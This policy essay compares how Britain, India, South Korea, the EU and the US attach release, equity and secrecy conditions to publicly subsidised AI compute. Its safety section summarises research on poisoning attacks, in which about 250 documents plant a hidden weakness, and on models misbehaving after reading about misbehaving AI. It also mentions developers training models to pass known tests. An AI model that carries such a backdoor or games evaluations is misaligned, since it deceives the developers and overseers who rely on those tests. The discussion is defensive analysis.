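The American outputs are easier to see because academics publish their work. They include a model that identifies crop pests, trained on 134 million paired images and descriptions. They also include KnotGym, a virtual environment from Cornell University for testing whether AI systems can tie and untie knots. The Cornell team presented its results at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

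The best evidence so far on AIRR is a survey in which about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said that the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because users were judging their own work and have an interest in the programme continuing, and "new innovations" could mean almost anything. A companion study estimates that Britain's public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent, but this is a forecast for the whole programme and doesn't show how much of the return goes to the public rather than to the companies.

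Most British companies don't depend on AIRR. Technopolis, another consultancy, found that industry relies heavily on commercial clouds, and estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. The 15% estimate is probably far too high. Technopolis acknowledged that its survey probably over-represented people who already use national machines, and it estimated current demand at 33 billion GPU-hours a year or more. Isambard-AI's 48 million would be about 0.15% of that.

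## India and South Korea: subsidised chips in return for equity or open models

India gives one start-up more computing time than any EU prize does, and expects a public model and a small shareholding in return. South Korea makes teams compete for chips in rounds and drops the weakest. It now plans to take shares too, in a much larger project.

### How India pays for the chips

The IndiaAI Mission is a ₹100 billion government programme (about $1.1 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar). It works largely through approved private computing providers, which numbered 15 by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

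Since January 2025, start-ups and researchers in India have been able to get 40% off GPU time. Companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) get better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying that the state covers these companies' whole computing bill.

The first company chosen was Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru. It got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Running around the clock, the chips would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, 36 times Cosine's allocation in Britain. ANI puts the total for 237 other subsidised projects at 9.3 million GPU-hours.

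Three more companies followed, including Gnani.ai and Gan.ai. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports that Gnani.ai would build a voice model and Gan.ai a multilingual one, and that the government had received 506 applications by the end of April 2025. By August 2026 the government had backed 20 proposals. The largest award went to BharatGen, a project at the university IIT Bombay, which received at least ₹9 billion, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*.

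### What the state gets from Sarvam

Published figures for Sarvam's subsidy differ. Outlook Business reports ₹987 million, while PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports ₹2.47 billion (about $27 million) in financial and computing support. The smaller figure is almost exactly 40% of the larger. The most likely explanation is that Sarvam got the ordinary 40% discount as a gift and the state covered the other 60% on different terms.

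Those terms probably include shares for the government. The call for proposals allowed it to take equity and to pay out its support as companies reached milestones, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*. The Free Press Journal later reported that the state was expected to hold 1 to 2% of Sarvam in exchange for computing support rather than cash.

CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 billion in June. At that valuation, the 60% share of the support, worth about $16 million, would buy 1.1% of the company, and the full amount would buy 1.8%. So the state seems to be paying roughly what private investors paid. Equity is a much firmer claim than Britain's right of first refusal, but it isn't clear whether the Indian government has actually received the shares.

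### The argument over opening Sarvam's models

India didn't clearly ask for open models at the start. When it picked Sarvam, critics including Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, objected that the government was spending taxpayers' money without asking for open models, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models it trained with private money. The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* discusses this complaint.

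Abhishek Singh, who ran the IndiaAI Mission, then said that the models it sponsored, including Sarvam's, would be publicly available. It is unclear whether Sarvam's contract requires this or the company simply agreed to it.

Sarvam has since released two models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B. *Sarvam's open-source bet*, from AI Tech Connect, reports that the company trained them from scratch, that they cover India's 22 scheduled languages, and that their licence allows commercial use. That licence is better for other businesses than the non-commercial one the EU's 2024 contest would have accepted.

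Some critics want companies to release more than model weights. The podcast *Make India Competitive Again* holds that software is open source only if people can freely access, modify and redistribute it. IndiaAI Mission's *Policy Brief on Open source AI in India* (2026), written with industry and research partners, says that data, code and weights can each be open to a different degree. Singh's promise covered "models", so a company could keep its data and training code private.

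A second dispute broke out in November 2026, when Sarvam said it would sell access to other developers' open-weight models, including several from China. Critics asked whether a company with subsidised chips should build a business on foreign models. The government denied any misuse, and Sarvam said its commercial platform ran on chips bought with private investment, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

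This answer is fair but incomplete, because a company that gets its training chips free has more private money left for other chips. Neither a shareholding of 1 or 2% nor a promise to release models gives the state much say over what the company does next. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that Sarvam must answer for the technology it was paid to develop, but they mostly blame the government for backing a few champions without building an industry around them.

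### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched its contest in June 2025 with five teams. The goal was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The state supplies chips, data and help with engineering costs, and the science ministry drops teams after each evaluation.

| Round | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, January 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI | Naver Cloud and NC AI out |
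| Second, August 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif Technologies | Motif out |
| Third, due February 2027 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | Two will remain |

The ministry had planned to drop one team in the first round but cut two. LG came top with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry then opened a new call to fill the gap, and the start-up Motif joined through it.

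It isn't established whether the ministry requires the contest's teams to release open weights, or which licences they have used. SK Telecom (2025) presented its first entry, a model with 519 billion parameters, as a public good. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that he wanted the models to come closer to the open-weight models used around the world. Neither statement is a release condition.

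### What counted as original

The project eliminated NC AI on its scores and Naver Cloud for breaking a rule. It accepts only models that a team has designed and pre-trained in Korea, according to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* reports that the ministry found Naver's entry failed this "sovereignty" test because of the weights in its encoder. An encoder is the part of a model that turns input such as an image into numbers the rest of the model can process.

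Naver disputed the decision, and Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* reports a complaint that the evaluators hadn't considered its explanation. The teams had ten days to object.

The rule is meant to give the government a model that no foreign company can withdraw or restrict. But developers routinely reuse each other's components, and open weights exist so that they can. A strict originality test makes teams use public chip-hours to rebuild parts they could have downloaded. The EU's 2024 contest had a similar rule.

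### Why the team with the best benchmark lost

The second round caused a different dispute. According to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark, while Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif still received the lowest total score in the round and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores.

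The explanation is in the weighting, which 서 (2026) sets out in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*:

- Benchmarks counted for 40 points, of which the international index made up 25 and a Korean test 15.
- Ten outside experts gave up to 35 points, including 15 for a team's expected impact and its plans to contribute.
- Users gave up to 25 points. The panel consisted of 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public.

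Motif's 10-point lead over Upstage, the next best team on the index, shrank to about 2.5 points when the ministry scaled the scores to a maximum of 25. Motif was five points behind the best team on the user panels, and it came last with the experts too. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026) gives Motif's total as 65.8. Averages reported in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"* (안, 2026) imply that the three survivors averaged about 70.

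Four points decided who kept the chips, and a different but equally reasonable weighting might have kept Motif in. The right weighting depends on what the public is supposed to get. Technical strength matters most if other developers will download and adapt the model, but the opinion of ordinary Koreans should count for more if the winner will run a service for them. The ministry defended its weighting, and Motif remained excluded.

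### Elimination as a way to enforce terms

In South Korea's contest, a team that fails one round gets no chips for the next. Most of the European and American schemes lack such a strong penalty. A synchrotron user who never publishes faces no set penalty, and the EU awarded its 2024 prizes before anyone had a model. The Korean ministry enforced its originality rule against one of the country's most prominent AI developers, which suggests that it could also enforce a release condition. It could refuse to evaluate any model whose weights weren't already public.

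The threat of elimination works only while another round remains. Once the ministry has picked its two finalists and given them their last chips, it will have no more leverage over them than anyone else does.

Elimination is also expensive, because several teams train separate models and the public pays for the losers' chips as well. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, admitted the contest "created a stigma" for eliminated companies. He thought it unavoidable because the state didn't have enough chips for everyone. India's milestone payments give the state similar leverage without publicly ranking companies, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has missed a milestone.

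### Korea turns to shares

By September 2026 the South Korean government doubted that its contest could produce a model good enough to matter. *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (Herald Economy, 2026) reports that the government had already spent 200 billion won (about $150 million) on the contest. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker who rejected the excuse that the world had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing all along and "what was lacking was our strategy".

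The contest will continue, with each of the two finalists due to receive 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. Alongside it, the government will start a "frontier AI" project with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. In October it planned to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity alongside private investors. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with 4.6 trillion won for developing a top-tier model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

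Ryu said equity could eventually let the public share in the returns. Bae instead said the ministry had first considered giving the frontier project to the contest's two finalists, but raising their allocation from about 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. It therefore switched from grants to equity and decided to hold a new open call, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

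The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha, who put the total at 16 trillion won (5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors), still warned that a company with that much capital could amount to a monopoly privilege for a few. If everyone paid the same price per share, the state would own about 31%, compared with India's 1 or 2% of Sarvam. A shareholder with nearly a third of a company can influence whether it releases its model.

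### Shares or open weights

A state shareholding addresses the most obvious objection to subsidised compute, that the company keeps all the profit from something the public paid for. Mint reported that founders in India welcomed the idea because it showed that the state had a stake in their success.

Most start-ups fail. If a government invests equally in ten companies at a fair price and nine collapse, the tenth has to become ten times as valuable for the state to get its money back. Later funding rounds usually shrink the state's percentage, so the company may have to grow even more. A shareholding also doesn't give a hospital or a rival start-up access to the model.

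Investors told Mint they worried about conflicts of interest. The ministry that owns part of Sarvam also decides who gets the next batch of chips, and Sarvam's competitors will apply for them. Korea has at least one safeguard, since its state-owned development bank will vet the investment, according to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026).

Open weights benefit people immediately and remain available if the company fails. They also benefit foreigners. An American cloud provider could host Sarvam-105B and sell access to it in India, as Sarvam plans to do with Chinese models. For a model built around Indian languages, that may be a small loss, since the main users are Indian whoever hosts it. *Make India Competitive Again* counts foreign use as a gain, because open models attract developers and bring influence abroad. Korea has more to lose, because it wants a general model that can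 compete with the best Chinese ones, and competitors anywhere could use such a model.

An open model also goes out of date. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to drop the contest's models as soon as a better Korean one exists. Shares in a company that keeps improving its models could hold their value for longer.

A government that takes both equity and open models has conflicting incentives, because releasing a model may lower the value of its shares. Sarvam's case suggests the conflict is manageable. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion even though it had agreed to give its subsidised models away, presumably because they expect it to earn money from services. One company's valuation in a booming market is weak evidence, though, and the conflict would be greater for a state that owned 31% of a company whose main asset was a single model. Korea would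 also have to decide who else may own shares in that company. In October Ryu said the ministry hadn't yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investors, who would share in any profit from the publicly funded chips.

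## Compute for AI safety research

Korea and India subsidise chips to get a product, and then have to settle who owns it. AI safety research, the study of how AI systems fail and how to make them reliable, mostly produces knowledge. A release condition is easier to apply to this research, because a finding about how models fail does little good until the people who build, buy or regulate them know about it. The condition still can't cover everything, because some findings would help criminals or hostile states, and some of the research is on models that companies haven't released.

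### Why publication suits most safety research

Much AI safety research consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Evaluations become more useful as people run them on more models, and interpretability tools improve when other groups find mistakes in them.

Geodesic Research, a charity-funded group, released nearly everything it produced in a project on Isambard-AI that tested whether a language model learns to misbehave by reading about AI that misbehaves. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), its researchers trained a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with one good option and one bad one. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model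 trained on extra material about well-behaved AI.

Geodesic released the models, the 4,174 test questions and about 11 billion tokens (word fragments) of invented text. It also reported that the method did not work against a related problem, in which training a model on a few unsafe examples makes it misbehave more generally.

OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). Like open weights, the datasets also help foreign companies, but the project's purpose was to make models safer.

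### What Britain sets aside

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI and funds research into its risks. In its compute roadmap, the government promises AISI a dedicated track on the AI Research Resource and lets it allocate that time itself, but does not specify the number of GPU-hours. The University of Bristol reports hours for several projects on Isambard-AI but not for the two safety projects it describes, so it is hard to tell how much compute goes to safety. The guarantee is still valuable because every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed.

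Outside groups can get computing time through the institute. Geodesic thanked it for access in a second study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Company staff can also take part, as Anthropic did when it worked with AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute on a study that used Isambard-AI.

AISI's Alignment Project is larger and has clearer rules. Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The 60 funded projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. According to DIGIT, the compute on offer was mainly commercial, with up to £5 million in cloud credits.

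Universities, non-profits and companies could all apply to the Alignment Project, and the lead applicant had to be an employee of the organisation applying. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), universities and non-profits typically received grants, while companies could receive venture capital in exchange for shares. A business that had already received more than £315,000 in small subsidies over three years could be ineligible.

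The recipient owns whatever it invents, and the funders get a free worldwide licence that they can pass on to others. Recipients must submit a final report, and the funders have some leverage because they pay monthly in arrears against milestones. But recipients have no general duty to publish. The funders decide publication limits case by case, and the terms include a warning that projects backed by venture capital may have to protect commercial information.

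The funders include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI's £5.6 million, announced in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, is about a fifth of the total. A researcher who found a serious flaw in a funder's model could have to ask that funder about publishing it. Nothing suggests that a company has blocked a paper, and Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer OpenAI's grant, may give the researchers some independence from the company. It would still be better if no company funder could delay a result.

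The project may not continue in this form. Ministers promised a second round for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year.

The institute's Challenge Fund was smaller and excluded companies. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that wouldn't happen without the money.

| Source of support | Amount | Who may apply | What recipients must publish | Who may delay publication |
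|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's share of the AI Research Resource | No figure in the roadmap | AISI chooses; users include a charity-funded group and a partnership with Anthropic | Not established | Not established |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, plus cloud credits | Universities, non-profits and companies | Set case by case; a final report goes to the funders | The funders |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000, with compute case by case | Universities and non-profits | Not established; progress reports go to AISI | Not established |
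| National Deep Inference Fabric (US) | Free remote use of large models | Researchers and students | Not established | Not established |

Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes help fund the Alignment Project, as do charities such as Schmidt Sciences. It is unclear whether they also reserve time on public machines for safety research.

### Studying a model without a copy of it

The last row of the table is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American interpretability project. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it, and it uses DeltaAI, a public AI cluster in Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* describes how the service keeps large open-weight models running on shared chips. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which of a model's internal values to read or change. The service runs the program on the shared model and returns the results, so a student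 can experiment on a model far too big for any machine in her department.

The Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* stresses that the researcher never takes custody of the model. The lab argues that closed models concentrate power in a few companies, while open ones leave nobody accountable for the damage they do. NDIF is meant to be a middle ground.

Public AI programmes could use the same method to set a release condition less strict than open weights. A company that trained a private model on a public machine could put it on a service like NDIF, where outsiders could study its failures but not download it. The service would have to limit what each user can read, because someone with enough readings of a layer's inputs and outputs could calculate its weights.

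### How governments test unreleased models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests companies' models before release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend a week or two on manual work, such as finding new ways around the model's safeguards. Specialists spend several weeks probing the most serious cases. The institute considers the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

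These arrangements are voluntary. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to inform governments about the risks and help the companies strengthen their systems.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Companies often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

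A company that lends a model for testing is in some ways like one that buys secret beam time, but the government's role is quite different.

| | Proprietary use of a US synchrotron | Government test of a company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The company | Mainly the government |
| Who does the research | The company, with technical help from staff | Government staff |
| Who pays | The company, at full cost | Apparently the government; NIST's announcement mentions no fee |
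| Who sees the results | The company | The government and the company |
| What the public gets | A fee and a non-secret report | Whatever the government chooses to publish |

The government gets information in return for the compute, so it makes sense not to charge the company. But the company also gets free expert advice on its product, and the public can't see how much advice it gets.

Britain's AISI publishes some of its findings. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI would release selected results but hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. AISI would also keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It has since published test results for four models from major companies and released its testing software, Inspect. The UK government's *Frontier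 AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a public overview of two years of tests, which AISI released in December 2025. NIST's announcement of the American agreements mentions no duty to publish.

Secrecy before a launch is reasonable, because a company would be unlikely to lend an unreleased model without its safeguards to a tester who had to publish immediately. Most of the commercial reason for secrecy ends when the model goes on sale. An institute could then publish which model it tested, for how long, and the main results, while withholding the test questions it wants to reuse. For models that never go on sale, it could at least publish how many it tested from each company each year.

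### When safety research is also product research

Customers want chatbots that follow instructions, don't make things up and resist hackers. Work on any of these is safety research in some sense, so a company could use public compute allocated for safety to improve its products.

Governments partly want companies to benefit from public safety research. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. The project also invests in start-ups that sell alignment products. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by scientists from many countries, makes a related point by labelling some work on testing for dangerous abilities an "area of mutual interest".

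The people who know most about AI safety often have a commercial interest in it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments. They disclose that several of the paper's recommendations, such as standards for security testing, could expand the market for Irregular's services. Another author, who co-founded a start-up that builds monitoring tools for AI agents, makes a similar disclosure. The recommendations may well be right, and a ban on anyone with a commercial interest would exclude many of the experts.

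A panel that hands out safety time could try several tests.

The panel could ask what the research is for, but this is the easiest test to game because the applicant writes the answer. A firm that wants its customer service bot to make fewer mistakes can describe the project as research on reliability. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that work by safety teams or famous safety researchers tends to be labelled as safety research by default, so a panel might also be too generous to well-known names.

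**Effect on the model.** *Safetywashing* argues that developers should claim a safety gain only for "differential progress", an improvement beyond what a more capable model would show anyway. A panel could ask applicants for both safety and capability scores. Geodesic would pass, since its models misbehaved far less while their average on seven general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. An applicant could game this test by choosing benchmarks that favour its model or by starting from an unusually bad one.

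The test can also lead a panel to reject good work. Developers adopt safety methods more readily when the methods reduce performance only slightly, and Geodesic's researchers hoped to remove the small loss they found. A panel that required a loss would favour methods that developers are less likely to use.

The panel could favour projects that will produce evaluations, tools and papers over those that will produce a finished model. A company could get round this by doing the research on public chips, publishing a paper with little detail, and using what it learned to train the product on its own machines. To prevent that, the award would have to name the outputs in advance, including the logs and code.

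The last test is whether a rival, a regulator or a university could use the results without buying anything. A company could technically pass with a tool that works properly only on its own model, so the panel could ask an outside group to run the tool on a different model before the company gets the last of its compute hours.

Combining the last two tests seems best, because neither depends on the applicant's motives. If a company has to release something others can use, it doesn't matter much that the research also improves its product, because its competitors can make the same improvement. A company that wants to keep the results for itself can pay for the compute time. A company could still take free compute time and then declare its results too dangerous to publish.

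### Withholding for hazard

Two safety studies on Isambard-AI took opposite approaches to releasing material that could be misused. Geodesic released all its data, including fictional stories about AI deceiving people. It acknowledged that someone could use the method to make models worse, but judged the effect modest and noted that there are simpler ways to do so.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Turing Institute, found that roughly 250 malicious documents in the training text could plant a hidden weakness in a model, almost regardless of the model's size. The researchers published the findings but withheld code and data that might help attackers. They argued that publishing the findings favours defenders, because an attacker has to plant the documents first and the developer can inspect the data and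 the model afterwards.

Both decisions look sensible, but in each case the researchers seem to have judged their own work, and the second team included staff from a company that sells models. The University of Bristol's older terms for Isambard-AI call for all results to be freely available. If those terms applied to the second team, they would have required it to release everything. Rules for a safety allocation should therefore explicitly cover hazardous results.

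Hazardous findings and commercial secrets need different rules. A company keeps a commercial secret from competitors to protect its value, but a hazardous finding needs to be kept from attackers, and competitors' security teams usually ought to know it as soon as possible. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) makes the case for giving early warning of a dangerous AI capability to the people who can defend against it. A company that says a finding is too dangerous to publish should therefore be willing to share it in confidence with AISI and with other developers who face the same problem, and if it refuses, it is probably protecting its lead.

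A small panel should make the decision, rather than the researchers, the company or a funder. AISI has expertise and links to the security services, but it relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models and does research with some of those companies. It could advise the panel without controlling it. The other members could be outside security specialists and academics, and nobody who works for the company concerned or takes its money should vote.

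The panel should withhold as little as it can. In the poisoning study, withholding the code and data was enough. The project's title, a short description and the general finding should normally be published on time. Similarly, people who use American synchrotrons for free must provide a public abstract, even if they never write a paper.

How long a finding is withheld should depend on the hazard. The embargoes at telescopes and X-ray sources are a poor guide, because they protect researchers' credit. A finding about a flaw in one company's model should be withheld no longer than the flaw takes to fix, and six months seems a generous maximum. Some details, such as working attack code or instructions for making a pathogen, stay dangerous much longer. The panel could review those every year and publish them unless it votes to keep withholding them. These periods are a judgement, since nobody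 seems to have measured how quickly hazardous AI findings become harmless.

### The case against any withholding

A sceptic would say that every exception of this kind grows. The public can't check a claim of danger without seeing the withheld work, and the panel sees mostly what the applicant shows it. Officials also have a reason to favour secrecy, because they will be blamed if a published paper helps an attacker, but nobody will notice a paper that never appeared. The AI Security Institute already withholds work broadly. *Our Research Agenda* leaves out all the institute's work on AI and dangerous science, and explains that the institute cannot publish its full methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

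Secrecy may also achieve little. A capable attacker who reads that 250 documents are enough can write their own code, while a small developer without a security team may need published code to test its defences. On this view, a public machine should take only work that its users can publish in full, and governments should do the rest on their own computers.

That rule would be simple, hard to abuse and suitable for most safety research. But research on the most worrying questions would move to companies' private machines and classified laboratories, where the public would learn even less. The poisoning study would have had to be published with its code, done elsewhere or dropped.

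The programme should instead make abuse unprofitable. A company that withholds results obtained with free compute could owe the full cost of that compute unless it has shared the results with other developers in confidence. It would then gain no advantage over its rivals by exaggerating the danger of publishing. The panel should also publish how many company requests it receives and grants. If it grants nearly all of them, the sceptics will have a strong case, and the programme should stop offering the exception to companies.

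## Which practices carry over to public AI compute

Companies will usually want to keep a result secret because they can sell it, rather than because it is dangerous. User facilities have long had rules for commercial secrecy, but AI training strains those rules in four ways.

With public AI compute, the model may itself be the product. The company can copy the model out, and refusing the company future computing time is then a weak penalty. Models also age quickly, so an embargo of several years may outlast most of a model's value. One project can also fill a machine. A synchrotron serves dozens of experiments at once, but an award of 2.4 million GPU-hours would occupy every chip in Isambard-AI for 18 days.

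### How fast a model loses value

GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market when OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Sixteen months later, Meta gave away the weights of Llama 3.1, which was about as good. OpenAI dropped GPT-4 from ChatGPT in the spring of 2025.

One case isn't enough to establish how fast a model's earnings fall, and there seems to be no good measurement. If a model's monthly earnings halve every *h* months, the share of its lifetime earnings still to come after an embargo of *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

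| Earnings halve every | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 13% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 35% |

For a general-purpose model, the first two rows look more realistic. The last row might suit a model for a small language or one bank's paperwork, where the big developers have little reason to compete.

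The table also applies to the public. By the time a three-year embargo ends, a general model is worth little to the company and about as little to a hospital or start-up that might have used it. Researchers lose less, because they can still learn how a model was trained long after the model has stopped being commercially useful.

### One start-up under five sets of rules

Suppose a start-up with 20 staff wants 100,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model to sell. That is 137 GPUs running for a month, and about a fifteenth of what Tilde used for its 30-billion-parameter model.

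The start-up could rent the chips and owe nobody a report, a paper or a model. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour as the mid-October price of completed rentals of Nvidia's H100 chip, at which the job would cost $274,000. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it would cost $353,000.

The table shows what it would get from five public schemes, assuming it is based in the right place for each.

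| Rules | Is it eligible? | What does it pay? | What must it release? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US non-proprietary | No, because the work aims at a marketable product | Would be free | Would have to intend to publish its results | No deadline |
| US proprietary | Yes on paper, but the job is far too small for INCITE | Full cost; no published rate per GPU-hour | A non-secret report; it keeps the weights | No public release date |
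| ALCC | Only if the model serves a Department of Energy research priority and the project already has funding | Nothing | A "meaningful list" of results and data, agreed with the laboratory | No deadline for the list; a report to the department at the end of the year |
| EuroHPC, small company | Yes | Nothing | Nothing to the public | A report to EuroHPC after the allocation ends |
| UK Innovator | Not now, as the call closed on 16 January 2026 | Nothing for the hours, but it had to fund the rest of the project | Nothing in the guidance; the award terms are unpublished | Not established |

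The ban on marketable products comes from Argonne National Laboratory's summary of the two standard contracts. INCITE expects to award at least 500,000 node-hours per project on Frontier, but the start-up needs only about 25,000. A proposal for a coding model would probably fail at ALCC too, because the Department of Energy may reject proposals unrelated to its mission without reviewing them.

Under the British scheme, companies that received free hours also had to put in substantial funds of their own. If UKRI valued the hours at £4 each, the rate Cosine's award implies, they were worth £400,000. A small company would then have had to put in at least £489,000 for experimental development, or £171,000 if UKRI accepted the work as industrial research.

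So the only scheme that would clearly accept this start-up today is the one that requires the least. EuroHPC JU's *AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), the rules for an earlier call, gave users three months after the allocation to write their final report.

### Free if published, paid if secret

This rule works at synchrotrons because it depends on one question that is settled before the experiment starts, and because most users are academics who want to publish anyway. The ban on commercial end results also keeps out the users most likely to abuse the rule.

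Asking whether a company will publish its results is too vague for AI, because a start-up that publishes a paper but keeps the model weights has still published its results. A company should therefore get free compute hours only if it releases the weights, and one that releases only a paper should pay at least part of the price.

A company also has to choose between free and paid hours before it knows whether the model is any good, and many would rather pay than risk giving away a success. A programme could give a company free hours on the understanding that the model will become public, but let it pay to keep the model private before the release date.

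Synchrotrons don't let users see their results before deciding whether to pay to keep them private, because users would then pay only for the results worth hiding. A public AI compute programme should charge more for a late decision. If one model in three is worth buying out, the company has to pay three times the market price of that model's compute to cover the compute used for all three. A lower multiple might still be fair, since the public gets the other two models, though they will be the worse ones.

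### What a paying company should pay

The American cost formula suits synchrotrons much better than AI supercomputers. It leaves out nearly all of the construction cost, which was about a fifth of the true cost of an hour in the earlier synchrotron example. On an AI supercomputer, the chips are a large part of the cost and become commercially obsolete in about five years.

Isambard-AI shows the size of the gap. Spreading its £225 million over five years at 48 million GPU-hours a year comes to 94p per GPU-hour, or £1.17 if the chips are busy 80% of the time. If electricity and staff cost as much again, which is only a guess, the true cost would be about £2.34. The American formula would charge a company about half of that as "full cost", so the company would still be getting a subsidy.

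Charging the market price avoids this, but there are several market prices. The advertised rate for an H100 in October was nearly 30% above the rate in completed rentals, although EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and periods. Prices also move quickly. The rate in completed rentals had risen 4.6% in the 30 days to mid-October before The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden glut. A facility that sets its rate once a year, as NSLS-II does, would soon be charging the wrong amount. It could instead set its rate monthly from an index of completed rentals, with its own true cost as a minimum.

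Private cloud providers can fairly complain if a public machine undercuts them. Many governments also want cloud companies of their own, and selling cheap computing time would work against that goal. If the public machine charges the market price, it takes customers only when it offers something better, such as thousands of linked chips in one place.

The drawback of charging market prices is that hardly any companies might pay them. EuroHPC has had a policy of charging market prices since 2021, and LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* still directs companies that don't qualify for free time to a pay-per-use service, but there is little sign of demand. Low demand doesn't matter much, because the price still stops companies from keeping their results secret while using public compute for free, even if they all end up renting from a cloud provider.

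### The same peer review for everyone

INCITE puts paying and non-paying projects through the same review. This works because computing hours are scarce and the reviewers are judging science, which they know how to do.

The first problem for a company is slow access. INCITE's call closes in June and access starts the following January. ALCC's most recent deadline was in January 2026, for time that began in July. If a model's earnings halve every six months, a start-up that waits six months with a finished design loses half of what it could have earned. EuroHPC JU allows four months to review its ordinary large projects and six for the very largest, but it decides on its Large Scale awards for AI companies much faster. That call has two cut-off dates a month, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*.

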